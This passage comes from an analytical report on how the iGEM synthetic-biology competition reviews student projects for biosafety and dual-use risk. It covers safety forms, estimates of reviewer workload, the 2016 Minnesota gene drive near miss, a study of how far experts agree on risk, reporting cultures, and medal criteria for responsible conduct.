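The aquarium team then fills in its safety form. In 2021 the first version was due on 25 June, with as much information as the team had by then. iGEM prefers students to fill in the form themselves, because it wants everyone in the field to learn to assess risks rather than leave it to the head of the laboratory. The version that the Zhejiang team copied has about thirty questions. Students state whether they plan anything that iGEM bans, name their organisms, describe their experiments, and list hazardous chemicals and AI tools. They also upload one or two photos of their laboratory, which most reviewers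 will not visit.

In the later questions, students have to imagine their project as a finished product and consider whom or what it might harm. Our team would have to say that its bacteria are meant to live in a device in people's homes, and explain what would happen if somebody emptied the device into a sink. Students also have to say whether they have discussed possible harms to health, the environment or security. A reviewer learns little from a yes, because a team can truthfully give that answer after a five-minute chat, but the question may prompt a team to have the discussion.

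The reviewers of the forms have varied. *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* describes a commercial partner whose certified safety professionals reviewed every project twice, once when most teams were about to start laboratory work and again when most had finished, and passed serious concerns to the committee. The 2025 handbook mentions only the committee as the reviewer of final forms. Either way, the committee makes the final decision on safety, according to iGEM (2020). A smaller community could use the same two levels, with one person reading everything and a few specialists seeing only the difficult cases.

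By autumn our students have replaced the blue colour with red, which is easier to see in greenish aquarium water. They record the change in the final version of the form, and their supervisor signs it to confirm that the team worked within the rules. The signature makes somebody with a career at the university answerable for the form. But in 2021 iGEM required a signature only on the final version, when the laboratory work was largely over. Supervisors are also not neutral, because they want their teams to compete.

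The last check is the judges' review of each team's public website. According to UH iGEM's *Team Dashboards* (2026), teams could edit their sites until 18 October 2026, 26 days before the final. Judges do most of their work at home during these weeks, reading the websites and watching a 15-minute video from each team. At the final, they have 25 minutes with the students. The reviewed safety forms are also public, so a judge can compare what a team declared with what it did. If the aquarium team's website showed red bacteria in a tank of live fish, a judge could report it to iGEM's safety staff.

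Judging can catch unapproved experiments that the forms cannot, because students who are proud of an experiment tend to describe it in detail even if they forgot to ask permission. But it comes too late to prevent the experiment. Judges are also there to score projects, and many are not safety experts.

Under iGEM's *Rules of Conduct* (2019), a team that breaks the rules can be ruled out for awards or disqualified from the competition. Leaving out safety information or missing a deadline can be enough to disqualify a team. iGEM can also report the team to its university, which may worry a supervisor more than losing a medal, because the supervisor still has to work there. A second committee of outside experts, the Responsible Conduct Committee, handles matters such as dishonesty.

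iGEM cannot lock a laboratory or confiscate a freezer. If a team drops out, it escapes the competition's penalties altogether. Strict penalties can also discourage honesty, because a student who notices in September that the team should have sent a check-in in June has to decide whether to own up. The rules leave the committee free to be lenient in such a case, but the student cannot be sure of this.

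Permission lasts for one season. If next year's students want to continue the aquarium project, they have to file new forms. They can copy the old answers for work that iGEM has already approved and that has not changed, and they get a faster decision on that work.

### How much work the reviewers have

The forms alone are a manageable amount of work. Suppose that 430 teams file two forms each and that a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each form:

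430 × 2 × 20 minutes = 17,200 minutes, or about 287 hours.

One person could do this in a little over seven 40-hour weeks. But most of the forms arrive in two batches, and teams need answers soon. iGEM would need 15 volunteers, each working five hours a week, to get through one batch of about 143 hours in two weeks.

The estimate of 20 minutes per form is an assumption and could easily be too low. If one form in ten takes an hour, the total rises to 344 hours. Having two people read every form would catch more mistakes but would raise the original 287 hours to 573.

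Reviewers also handle requests for permission, but teams don't need to ask about organisms and parts on the White List. Suppose each project uses six organisms and parts, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes to decide on each. Without the list, reviewers would spend 90 minutes on each project's requests. If the list covered nine out of ten items, they would spend an average of nine minutes.

| | Without a White List | With a White List |
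|---|---|---|
| Requests for permission | 2,580 | 258 |
| Hours spent on requests | 645 | 65 |
| Hours spent on safety forms | 287 | 287 |
| Total hours | 932 | 352 |

On these invented but plausible figures, the list cuts the total by more than 60 per cent. It probably also improves decisions, because a reviewer who has approved ordinary *E. coli* two hundred times in a row may well approve the next request without reading it. Teams also avoid waiting several days for permission to use something everyone knows is safe.

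If iGEM puts something dangerous on the list by mistake, however, no check-in will reveal the error, and the next chance to catch it is the safety form. The table also leaves out the work of keeping the list up to date, writing policies and answering questions. A grant from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, helped iGEM expand its safety programme. A community that relies only on volunteers may not manage as much review, even if it copies all of iGEM's forms.

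### How well the review works

The *Salmonella* case is good evidence that reviewers read at least some requests carefully. It is weaker evidence about the system as a whole, because its authors chose it as worth writing about. Figures on how often teams break the rules, or how often the committee refuses a request, would be more useful, but neither the 2021 policies nor the safety pages of the 2025 handbook include any. Such figures would still be hard to interpret, because a rise in recorded violations could mean that teams had become careless or that reviewers had started to look harder.

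Some of the few available numbers come from a 2018 survey on awareness of dual-use research by the iGEM team from Bielefeld, Germany, which received 249 responses from 63 iGEM teams and 86 universities. *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* reports that 61 per cent of respondents did not know what "dual use" meant, and 60 per cent did not know whom to contact with questions or concerns, even though all iGEM teams had to file safety forms by then. One likely explanation is that one or two members of a team fill in the form and the others hardly notice it. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for iGEM as a whole, but people who answer a survey about dual-use research are probably more interested in the subject than most.

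Most published accounts of the system come from people who helped to build or run it. Oye set up the committee and co-wrote the paper on the 2013 screening. Gillum reviews safety forms. *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* is also an insiders' account. Insiders know things that nobody else could report, and this article describes problems openly, but most of them are in export controls, DNA screening and university teaching, and it contains much less criticism of iGEM's own review. Guan and colleagues, who were outsiders, studied how teams dealt with safety requirements that iGEM has since replaced.

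There is also no comparison group of similar students doing similar projects without iGEM's review, which would be needed to measure the review's effect. Such students are hard to find, and iGEM could hardly exempt half its teams from review as an experiment. It could compare seasons before and after a rule change, such as the 2025 restriction on high school teams, but projects also change from year to year for other reasons.

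University reviews make it even harder to tell how much iGEM contributes to safety. iGEM's *Safety Check-In* (2021) reminds teams that review by iGEM's committee does not replace their institution's review, and that they have to follow local rules even if everything they use is on the White List. So when nothing goes wrong, it may be mostly because of the university's biosafety committee.

Some teams, for instance those from community laboratories, have no such committee. If their research involves human subjects, iGEM expects them to consult national and international guidance and outside experts instead. iGEM may be the only outsider that checks these teams' work, so separate figures on their check-ins and violations would show more about the review than figures for the whole competition.

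## What reviewers missed and where they disagreed

Nobody knows how often iGEM's reviewers overlook a risky project, because most such projects are never discovered. Two were discovered, in 2016 and 2018, and iGEM counts both as near misses. The first led to a new policy, and the second later became one of four test cases in an experiment on how much reviewers agree.

### The Minnesota gene drive

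An animal with two different copies of a gene normally passes each copy to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that nearly all offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals.

Suppose one mosquito in a large population carries an ordinary new gene, and every pair of mosquitoes leaves two surviving young. On average, one of the carrier's two young inherits the gene, so the number of carriers stays at about one. With a perfect gene drive, both young inherit it, so the number of carriers doubles each generation and reaches about a thousand after ten generations.

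Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria mosquitoes and invasive species. But a drive that escaped from a laboratory could cross borders and keep spreading for generations, and nobody is sure how to assess that risk.

*College students almost engineer controversial gene drive* (Swetlitz, 2016) reports that in spring 2016, some undergraduates at the University of Minnesota read a paper on gene drives by the Harvard geneticist George Church. They thought it was "super cool" but soon began to worry about what could go wrong. The students decided to build a gene drive in yeast, along with a second drive that would reverse its effects. They did not know that researchers had built a reversal drive in yeast the year before.

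The students chose a yeast strain that was unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and they sterilised their waste. They also planned to keep an essential component of the drive separate from the rest so that the whole drive could not spread.

Contaminated equipment and a fridge that was not cold enough delayed the project for months. By the October deadline, the students had assembled two of the three parts of the reversal drive and none of the gene drive itself, although they stated in their public abstract that they had created both drives.

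On 30 October 2016 they presented their work in Boston to hundreds of students, supervisors and judges. Most of the questions were about safety. Kenneth Oye, by then co-chair of iGEM's safety committee, asked some of them, partly to show the audience that a gene drive was "something you don't screw around with". The students had not expected this. One of them, Kathryn Almquist, told Swetlitz afterwards that she was relieved they had not finished the drive, because they were perhaps not experienced enough for it.

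Kevin Esvelt, a gene drive expert at MIT, did not consider the project dangerous. It was a near miss because many people could have asked about it earlier and did not.

### Why nobody asked earlier

The Minnesota team filled in iGEM's safety form, and a certified biosafety professional from outside iGEM reviewed it without flagging the project. *iGEM and Gene Drives* suggests that many such professionals had not heard of gene drives in June 2016. iGEM's screening looked for familiar dangers, such as parts from pathogens, organisms under export control and invasive species. The team was using ordinary yeast and a harmless strain of *E. coli*, so its plans raised no concerns.

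The university did not notice either. Its biosafety office did not require researchers to report gene drives, and nobody had told it about the project. iGEM had been relying on a check that never happened. Some universities do have such rules. Iowa State University's *Guidance for the Use of Gene Drive Technology in Research* warns that common gene-editing tools can create gene drives, a useful warning for researchers who don't intend to build one.

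The students themselves had seen the hazard. The Minnesota iGEM team's *Team:Minnesota/Safety* (2016) explains that escaped yeast could change other yeast populations in unintended ways, and that the altered genes might reach other species. The students would probably have described this hazard in June if they had filled out a form with a question about what would happen if the organism escaped and bred.

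iGEM's safety committee had also seen it coming. It discussed gene drives at its annual meeting in September 2015 but assumed it had several years to write a policy. Oye told Swetlitz that he had not expected students to try before 2017. Esvelt, who attended as an adviser, remembered an agreement that there would be no gene drives at iGEM, whereas Oye remembered only an exploratory discussion. Whoever is right, nobody told the teams.

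*iGEM and Gene Drives* counts 11 months from the paper that proved the principle in yeast to the students' project, which may understate how much warning there was. According to Swetlitz, the first paper on this type of drive in yeast had come out eight months before the September 2015 meeting, which would put the gap at about 21 months. Swetlitz may be counting from a draft posted online, and *iGEM and Gene Drives* from the journal version. Even 21 months is short for a committee that revises its rules once a year, but it would have been enough time to post a warning on the website before the 2016 season.

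Accounts also differ on when iGEM found out. *iGEM and Gene Drives*, which Oye co-wrote, states that iGEM did not realise what the team was doing until the team arrived to present. In 2016, Oye said that safety officials had known about the project before the event from the team's website and had seen no immediate danger. Perhaps only a few committee members had read the website. Oye's 2016 account deserves some weight because he gave it to Swetlitz within weeks of the event. In both versions, nobody contacted the students while they could still have changed their plans.

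The same problem affects official lists of dangerous organisms. In *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists*, Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) describe a bacterium that causes an anthrax-like disease. Scientists identified it in 2010, but the US government didn't add it to its control list until 2016. Species lists are still useful for deciding who may own a pathogen, but they are less useful for new risks. For these, Millett and colleagues recommend lists of harmful functions or broader principles. One of their examples is a gene drive, which is worrying because of its effect on inheritance, whatever species carries it.

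### A policy and six false alarms

The committee began drafting a policy during the 2016 final. Leading gene drive researchers reviewed it, iGEM adopted it within days, and the public version appeared in February 2017. The committee could work this fast because several members had already studied gene drives elsewhere and knew whom to call, and because it had discussed the main questions at a meeting in 2015.

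Under the policy, a team that wants an exception first sends the committee a more detailed risk assessment than other projects need. It then holds a conference call with at least one researcher who has worked with gene drives and one current or former regulator who knows them. These experts help the team improve its plans, and the committee considers the revised plans before deciding. Teams from countries with their own guidance on gene drives must also explain how they will follow it.

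This only works if iGEM learns of the project. Teams must declare gene drives themselves, but many don't know or don't follow the rules. Reviewers therefore also check safety forms and team websites for undeclared work. Optional workshops give staff another chance to hear about unusual plans.

iGEM's first definition of a gene drive, on its 2017 policy page, was too broad. iGEM wanted to define gene drives by what they do, so that the policy would still apply as technology changed, but the definition also covered any organism capable of sexual reproduction that had certain gene-cutting enzymes built into its genome. Three teams declared gene drive projects in 2017 and another three in 2018, and the committee found that none of the six was building one. Some had inserted an enzyme at random places in the genome, where it would not spread. Others were working with body cells, which do not pass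 genes on to offspring.

*iGEM and Gene Drives* treats these false alarms as a weakness of defining gene drives by function, but the wording of the 2017 definition suggests almost the opposite. Part of it described a tool rather than an effect, so a team that had put one of the enzymes into a genome at random fitted the definition fairly well. These students seem to have correctly read a rule that was too broad.

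The revised definition starts with the purpose of a gene drive, which is to bias how often offspring inherit a genetic marker. iGEM's 2019 policy page also excludes random insertion and cells that cannot reproduce sexually. The committee agreed on the new text in November 2018 and immediately posted it on the old season's website, because teams start planning as soon as a final is over and the new website was still months off. Later, while writing up the case, the authors noticed that readers might mistake the definition's examples for a complete list, so they added "not limited to".

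Six false alarms in two years took up some of the committee's time but did no harm. Too narrow a definition would have been worse, since nobody would have heard about the projects it left out. It may be sensible to make a new rule too broad at first and narrow it after a season or two.

### Did the policy make projects safer or put students off?

By early 2022, no iGEM team had done gene drive research since Minnesota, and none had declared any since the definition changed. *iGEM and Gene Drives* suggests that teams may take the default "no" as a signal to stay away, that they may dislike the extra paperwork, or that iGEM may talk them out of the idea in early conversations. These are all forms of deterrence. No team has taken a real gene drive through the whole review, so there is no evidence on whether the review would make one safer.

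The missing declarations have other possible causes too. The new definition was meant to stop false alarms, so it accounts for part of the drop from three declarations a year to none. Some teams may have built something that counts as a drive without declaring it. The Minnesota students also failed to finish their drive in a season, which would discourage anyone who read about it.

The five seasons without an attempt to build a gene drive could even be luck. If an average of one team every three years would have tried without the policy, a run that long would still happen by chance about 19 per cent of the time. iGEM has collected data on how many teams are interested in gene drives, which could help settle the question, but *iGEM and Gene Drives* includes no figures from it.

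Deterring students from gene drive work may be acceptable, because beginners with one summer are poorly placed to work on something that could spread through a wild population, and experienced researchers can do the same experiments. Some community laboratories reached similar conclusions. One in Virginia told Swetlitz that it did not allow gene drives at all, and one in California said it would want a long conversation first. But the policy also discourages students like those from Minnesota, who chose the topic because they wanted to make gene drives safer.

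### How far experts agree

A reviewer who notices a risk still has to decide how serious it is. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) tested whether experienced reviewers agree on this. In 2021 they recruited 18 experts, from a pool that included past iGEM reviewers, and 49 recent iGEM participants. All were volunteers, and iGEM (2021) expected the full set of reviews to take each person about four and a half hours.

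Each participant assessed up to four real iGEM projects that had raised some concern. For each project, they read a few pages based on the team's own safety form and answered questions about possible harms and benefits. They then rated the overall dual-use risk from 1 to 5 and considered eight measures, ranging from more training to stopping the project. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project.

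| Team | Aim of the project | What the team did about the risks | Experts who favoured stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wageningen, 2019 | Protect crops from bacterial disease, with the help of insects | Discussed misuse with biosafety experts, designed the project with safety in mind and consulted iGEM on how to communicate it | 2 of 8 |
| Sydney, 2019 | Make the hallucinogen psilocybin more cheaply for research on mental illness | Got local approval, limited the concentrations and controlled access to the laboratory | 1 of 8 |
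| Bielefeld, 2017 | Widen the range of proteins that scientists can design | Consulted experts and wrote a report on safety | None |
| SZU-China, 2018 | Make a fungus better at controlling cockroaches | Added a genetic off-switch but did not address misuse | None |

The experts disagreed widely. Their risk ratings for two projects covered four of the five points on the scale. Their estimates of how much of today's synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3 to 100 per cent.

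Two experts who had assessed the same project agreed on about 60 per cent of the measures on average. This is less than it sounds. The experts recommended 2.43 of the eight measures per project, or about 30 per cent. Two people who each picked 30 per cent of the measures at random would agree on a measure if both chose it or both left it out:

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, or 58 per cent

This comparison is rough, because some measures were more popular than others, but it suggests that the experts agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance. They agreed most, 81 per cent of the time, on whether to modify or stop a project, mainly because few of them wanted to do either.

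The students' ratings varied no more than the experts'. On average, the students saw more risk (2.93 points against 2.32) and recommended more measures (3.61 against 2.43), even though 29 per cent of them, and none of the experts, thought synthetic biologists were generally too cautious. Greene and colleagues suggest that experts have seen more projects fail and know better what safety measures cost. The widest gap was over psilocybin, which students rated at 3.50 and experts at 1.80. The two groups may have differed on whether making an illegal drug counts as dual-use research.

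Students rated each project twice, before and after answering the detailed questions about harms and benefits. Their average rating did not change, which is some evidence that a long form does not make people reconsider. However, some students may have raised their ratings while others lowered theirs, and the questions may have affected something other than the rating, such as which precautions a student would take. The experts gave only one rating, so the study cannot show whether the questions changed their minds.

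Greene and colleagues point out several reasons why real committees may disagree less. Their participants worked alone and could not ask the teams for more information, though some wanted to. The four projects were borderline cases, because iGEM's rules exclude obviously dangerous work and the researchers had left out obviously harmless work. All the experts lived in the United States, Canada or Europe, while the students came from almost every inhabited continent, so language and culture may explain some of the gap between the groups. With so few participants, the study could reliably detect only large differences between experts and students, about 0.9 points or more on the five-point scale.

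One of the researchers' simplifications may hide disagreement. They counted a measure as recommended whether a reviewer wanted the team to "seriously consider" it or thought the team should not continue without it. So the two experts counted as favouring stopping the Wageningen project may have wanted only a serious discussion of whether to stop.

Reviewers in other fields often disagree too, but not always. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites studies in which agreement between reviewers of grant proposals was only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. But *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among experts assessing proposals for a large European research programme, even before they discussed the proposals.

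### The project that worried experts least

The experts gave their lowest average risk rating, 1.60, to the cockroach project by SZU-China, a team from Shenzhen University, and none favoured stopping it. Yet iGEM regards the project as a near miss, and in 2019 it introduced new policies on gain-of-function work, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The concern was that someone could use the same approach to make other disease-causing organisms more harmful.

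The iGEM page *Team:SZU-China/Safety* (2018) covers lab coats, fire exits, waste and the off-switch meant to kill the fungus if it escaped from its trap, but it does not mention misuse. One sentence is about "self-repairing concrete", which is unrelated to the team's cockroach project. It was probably left over from another project, in which case the team treated part of the page as a formality.

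The project won the prize for best manufacturing project and came third overall, according to Wiki FKKT's *Cockroach terminator*, a page on a student-written wiki. iGEM's safety concerns either arose after the judging or had little effect on the result.

The experts in the study may have overlooked a real danger, or iGEM may have been too cautious. The experts and iGEM could also both be right, since a near miss is a failed safeguard and need not involve a large risk. Nobody on the team seems to have considered misuse, and iGEM did not make them do so in time. The next team to skip this step might have a more dangerous project. The study cannot show which explanation is correct, because nobody knows the true risk of any of the four projects.

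### How many reviewers a panel needs

The US government's dual-use policy requires the American institutions it covers to have a panel of at least five people assess dual-use research. Greene and colleagues calculated how often a panel of this size would include nobody who favours stopping a project.

For the Wageningen project, 2 of 8 experts favoured stopping, so the chance that a randomly chosen expert does not is 6 in 8, or 0.75. The chance that this is true of all five members is:

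0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.237, or 23.7 per cent

For the Sydney project, with 1 of 8 in favour of stopping, the same calculation gives 51.3 per cent, so about half of such panels would have no member to raise the objection. Discussion might then make matters worse, because groups that start out in agreement tend to become more certain.

Larger panels would lower the chance only slowly. To bring it below 10 per cent, the Wageningen project would need 9 reviewers and the Sydney project 18.

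| Panel size | No objector if 2 in 8 experts object | No objector if 1 in 8 experts object |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.7% | 51.3% |
| 9 | 7.5% | 30.1% |
| 18 | 0.6% | 9.0% |

These figures rest on very few people, and one expert accounts for the whole difference between the two columns. When 2 of 8 reviewers object, the true share of objectors could plausibly be anywhere between about 3 and 65 per cent. At 3 per cent, a panel of five would have no objector about 85 per cent of the time, and at 65 per cent this would almost never happen. The calculation shows how easily a small panel can miss a minority view, but it doesn't justify choosing exactly nine reviewers.

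The objectors may also be wrong. Including one on a panel is still useful because the panel hears the argument for stopping, even if it then approves the project for good reasons.

Nine reviewers for every project would be too many for iGEM. At 20 minutes per form, nine reviews for each of 430 teams would take 1,290 hours per round, compared with 143 hours for one review each. A large panel makes sense only for the few projects that a first reader finds difficult. For the rest, it would take less time to ask one reviewer to make the best case against the project, whatever their own opinion of it.

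### Private ratings and stated reasons

Greene and colleagues recommend that panel members form their own views in private and then share them in full before any discussion starts. Otherwise people tend to settle on the first idea someone mentions, or defer to the most senior or confident person. Even a panel of three volunteers on a video call can do this with almost no extra effort.

Private ratings also preserve a record of disagreement, which discussion can hide. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* summarises earlier studies in which two groups of reviewers discussed the same submission separately. Discussion increased agreement within each group but not between the groups, and often moved the groups further apart. A panel's unanimity may therefore result only from its discussion.

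Reviewers should also write down who or what they think might be harmed, and how. A score of 4 alone could mean that a reviewer fears an accident, theft from the laboratory or misuse of the published results, and each calls for a different precaution. In the psilocybin case, written reasons would probably have shown quite soon that only some people were rating the danger of drug crime. Asking how harm could occur might also have exposed the Minnesota project, because the students had an answer.

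Where reviewers agree, organisers can turn their judgement into a rule instead of discussing each case. Participants recommended tighter security for the psilocybin project more than 80 per cent of the time. Greene and colleagues suggest making this the default for projects with mind-altering drugs, perhaps with exceptions on request.

### Reporting mistakes

Reviewers cannot learn from near misses that nobody reports, and people in many workplaces seem to report few of them. In one study cited in *Incident and Adverse-Event Reporting in Undergraduate Dental Education*, 42.4 per cent of the participants had witnessed a medical error but only 3.4 per cent had reported one. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* compared workers' questionnaire answers with official accident reports and found that 13 of 29 accidents were missing from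 the reports. Neither group is much like an iGEM team, but students who want a medal have at least as much reason not to report errors and accidents.

One response to this is a just culture, which means treating honest mistakes as lessons while still punishing recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing. *Trust, but Verify* (Snyder, Wentzel and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from aviation, where safety experts define it as "an atmosphere of trust in which people are encouraged, even rewarded," for sharing safety information, but also know what behavior is unacceptable. The idea grew out of a compromise between blaming individuals for everything and blaming only the system.

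Since 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration has enforced its rules according to this idea. An inspector who finds an honest mistake works with the people involved to fix the cause. Snyder and colleagues want similar oversight for high-risk biology, starting with advice and moving to fines if a laboratory refuses to improve or keeps repeating the problem. Reckless or deliberate breaches would lead straight to punishment, even if they were reported.

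They note that American accident rates in aviation have fallen in almost every year of the past decade. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since aircraft and training may have improved over the same period. The hospital evidence is more about the number of reports than about safety itself. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* found that 59.1 per cent of nurses thought an explicit no-blame policy would help them report, 58.6 per cent thought anonymous or confidential reporting would, and 48.7 per cent thought shorter forms would. At another hospital, an anonymous and confidential reporting system was associated with a 33.6 per cent rise in reports. Evidence is mixed on measures meant to make staff feel safe enough to speak up.

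The main argument for protecting people who report problems is that they often know things nobody else can find out. An organiser who punishes a team for admitting a mistake probably discourages later reports. iGEM treated the Minnesota students roughly as a just culture would. The students had broken no published rule, and the committee questioned them and worked with them. Their openness helped iGEM write its policy, and *iGEM and Gene Drives* later made the case public so that others could learn from it, though this took more than five years.

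There are also good arguments against it. A team could skip a check-in on purpose, finish the experiment and then confess to avoid the penalty. Teams that had waited for permission would rightly feel cheated. Somebody also has to decide whether a mistake was honest, and students may not trust that decision if it comes from the committee that can disqualify them. Snyder and colleagues also warn of false accusations, which rivals could use to stop a project or damage a reputation. Anonymous reporting makes false accusations easier to make and harder to check.

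Keeping incident reports secret protects the people who make them but can prevent others from learning from the incidents. The University of Texas Medical Branch has kept a public database of all potential exposures in its research laboratories since 2002, so even an institution with a reputation to lose can be open about incidents. *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* (Decroly, Berche and colleagues, 2026) calls instead for a secure platform on which laboratories can share accidents and near misses. For a student competition, a short public summary without the team's name would usually be enough, although other teams could often guess which team it was.

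iGEM's written rules are stricter than its treatment of the Minnesota team. Its 2019 policy page promises nothing to a team that reports its own mistake. iGEM could let such a team keep its chance of a medal but exclude the results of the unapproved experiment from judging. Students would then gain nothing by breaking the rule and lose little by admitting it. Reports could go to someone who has no part in judging, and the promise would have to be in the rules before the season starts, so that students know about it when they need it.

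## Training and rewards for responsible conduct

Reviewers can only judge what a team tells them, so iGEM also needs students who look for risks themselves. Like many organisations, it offers guidance and optional workshops. More unusually, it also ties medals to responsible conduct, and a team that cannot explain why its work is good for the world gets no more than a bronze.

### What the medals require

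iGEM calls this part of a project Human Practices. Peter Carr, its director of judging at the time, defined the term in iGEM's *Human Practices* (2018) as the study of a project's effects on the world and of the world's effects on the project. Students might ask farmers whether they would use an engineered bacterium, find out which laws apply to it, or ask a critic what could go wrong. Then they are supposed to reconsider their design.

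iGEM has counted Human Practices in its judging since 2008, according to *Left to their own devices* (Balmer and Bulpin, 2013). At first it was one of several ways to qualify for a gold medal. *Challenges for the European governance of synthetic biology for human health* (Douglas and Stemerding, 2014) quotes a criterion that asked for "a new approach to an issue of Human Practice", which rewarded originality more than care. By 2017 Human Practices was a silver medal criterion. iGEM (2017) wanted teams to convince the judges that they had thought carefully about whether their work was safe and responsible, and cautioned them about standard surveys, which are easy to run and may change nothing.

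In its 2025 judging handbook, iGEM describes three medals. Each one includes the requirements of the medal below it:

- For bronze, a team presents its work, states who did what and contributes something useful to future teams.
- For silver, it goes through at least one cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and explains how it has determined that its work is "responsible and good for the world".
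- For gold, it impresses the judges in three special-prize categories of its choice. At least one must come from a list of six engineering categories, such as modelling, and at least one from a list of nine specialisations.

The specialisations include Integrated Human Practices and Safety and Security, as well as hardware and entrepreneurship. A team can therefore choose modelling, measurement and hardware, and win gold without doing more Human Practices work than silver requires. Other teams choose to do more, and University of Michigan's *Michigan Synthetic Biology Team Earns Gold at International iGEM Competition in Paris* (2025) describes one that won gold with Human Practices, education and modelling.

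The silver requirement isn't very strict. Six judges vote on each criterion, and a tie counts in the team's favour, so a team needs to convince only three of them. The judges look for evidence on a designated page of the team's website and may treat the criterion as unmet if it isn't there. A team that had careful discussions but wrote them up badly could therefore do worse than a less careful team with a better write-up.

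For the Integrated Human Practices category, teams must think about consequences and show that what they learned changed the purpose, design or execution of their project. Few can expect to win the prize. NYU Abu Dhabi (2025), whose team won it that year, reports that it went to one team in each of three age groups, out of 421 teams. But a team can count the category towards gold without winning the prize, so the criteria probably influence far more students than the prize does.

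The Safety and Security Award goes to teams that help others reduce risks as well as managing their own. A Chinese high school team won praise for measuring how well its two-layer gel kept engineered bacteria from escaping. In 2017, a team from Lethbridge, Canada, realised that a method in its project could help someone get dangerous DNA past suppliers' checks. The students wrote software to study the problem and alerted the suppliers before publishing anything.

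iGEM holds up projects like these as models. Bao describes this as building a culture by celebrating great examples of responsible work, and iGEM's *Human Practices* (2017) offers teams a collection of exemplary projects along with tips and reading. Beginners need examples, since "good for the world" could mean almost anything. The drawback is that examples also show students what judges like.

### Teams that changed their plans

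The best safety example in the 2025 handbook comes from the 2018 team at Bielefeld University in Germany. The students were working on a way to recycle electronics when they realised that someone might use their system to do harm. They also learned that most dual-use rules would not cover it, because it involved no pathogens. They changed the project to make misuse less likely, although no regulator had asked them to.

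The same students then ran the survey in which most respondents did not know what "dual use" meant. They designed workshops on the subject for other iGEM teams, and any team that held one could put a badge on its website. According to iGEM, the badge gave other teams an immediate incentive to deal with dual-use research. It cost almost nothing, so the idea is attractive for organisers without a budget, but the badge does not show that anyone learned from the workshop.

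In 2019 a team from São Carlos in Brazil wanted to send engineered bacteria into the stratosphere on a probe to test whether they could resist radiation. The students weren't sure whether this would count as releasing the bacteria into the environment. They contacted more than 40 agencies, which gave very different answers, and they sent up ordinary yeast instead. The medal criteria may not be the only reason for this, since iGEM's ban on releasing engineered organisms would probably have raised the same question.

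A team can evidently do very well in iGEM's Human Practices by listening to its future customers, without giving much thought to misuse. Before starting laboratory work, Calgary's 2019 team asked farmers, manufacturers and regulators about its plan to remove chlorophyll from canola oil. They described problems at other stages of production, so the team added tools for predicting frost and grading seeds. These tools were unrelated to safety, but they made the project more useful, and iGEM presents it as excellent Human Practices.

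A responsible team does not always end up with a low-risk project. Wageningen's 2019 team consulted biosafety experts and designed its insect project with safety in mind, yet some later reviewers favoured stopping it.

### When ethics becomes a performance

If judges score responsibility, students may learn to look responsible. Balmer and Bulpin, two sociologists, raised a related concern after following the University of Sheffield's 2010 team for ten months. Its six students were engineering bacteria to detect cholera in water. The study draws on 27 interviews, including some with participants and advisers from seven other institutions.

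Balmer and Bulpin argue that iGEM had narrowed the idea of Human Practices. At SynBERC, where the term came from, it included how researchers work together and treat each other from day to day. In iGEM it had come to mean mainly the ethical, legal and social implications of a finished product, which often did not exist yet. Balmer and Bulpin attribute the narrowing partly to the competition's norms and awards. In 2007, for example, a social science student on the Berkeley team kept notes on everyday life in the laboratory, but her work ended up being used to address questions about who would own the team's inventions.

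The students also could not make some choices themselves. Sheffield's funding required a project on a water industry problem, so the students could discuss how to build their sensor more freely than whose problems to solve.

As an alternative, Balmer and Bulpin had the students map the people, tools and institutions that their project depended on, in the style of an electrical circuit diagram. The students spent several hours a week mapping these and reflecting on their project. Few teams would find that much time without a sociologist to encourage them. Balmer and Bulpin developed the method and helped the team while studying it, so they are not neutral judges of whether it worked better than iGEM's version. Their evidence also comes from one team in 2010, which is not enough to establish how common the problem was or whether it persists under today's criteria.

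UH iGEM's *Human Practices Strategy Guide* (2026), written by a Houston team for its own newcomers, gives some idea of how students respond to these criteria. The guide asks newcomers to imagine showing a judge a page with an expert's quote on one side and a before-and-after change to the project on the other. They have evidence for gold if the page would convince the judge, and otherwise just "a nice conversation". The team also describes people's answers to questions about fairness as "wiki gold".

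The playbook also includes an invented example of an interview that earns gold. An ethicist objects to the phrase "anti-aging", and the team replaces it with a more accurate one but leaves the scientific plan unchanged. Better wording is useful, but it is about the easiest change a team can make.

Yet the Houston team has a method that would be valuable even without judges, because it makes inconvenient warnings harder to forget. Students log important advice, recording what an expert said, which decision it affects, what they changed or declined to change, and why. Somebody has to sign off each decision. Every Friday the students check whether that week's conversations should change anything, and they must report any new safety concern to the project coordinator within 24 hours.

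iGEM has tried to make empty displays less rewarding. iGEM (2021) told teams that Human Practices is not any particular set of activities, which should discourage box-ticking. In 2025 it asked judges to look for teams that had consulted critics, and not only friends and family, and that were honest about the limits of their work. Teams should not "market" synthetic biology to the public. They may also enter no more than three special-prize categories, which is meant to favour quality over quantity. These rules deal with pointless activities better than with Balmer and Bulpin's main complaint. Judges still find it much easier to see what a team did outside the laboratory than whether its youngest member felt able to object to an experiment.

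Douglas and Stemerding are more favourable, arguing that Human Practices socialises newcomers into "a culture of responsibility" because students reflect on a project while they can still change it. They reached this view after a European project in which they asked experts about the ethics of health products that might be decades away, and struggled to turn the answers into policy advice. So they share the sociologists' doubts about speculative ethics but are more hopeful that iGEM can avoid it. Their evidence comes from workshops with experts, and they did not measure any effect on students.

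A change that students make to please a judge can still make their project safer, so their motives may matter less than what the judges reward. The current criteria favour visible changes, so a team that chooses a harmless project from the start has less to show than one that begins with a risky project and tones it down. iGEM could correct this by giving credit for ideas that a team rejected on safety grounds, provided the students wrote down their reasons at the time.

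### What scientists do without medals

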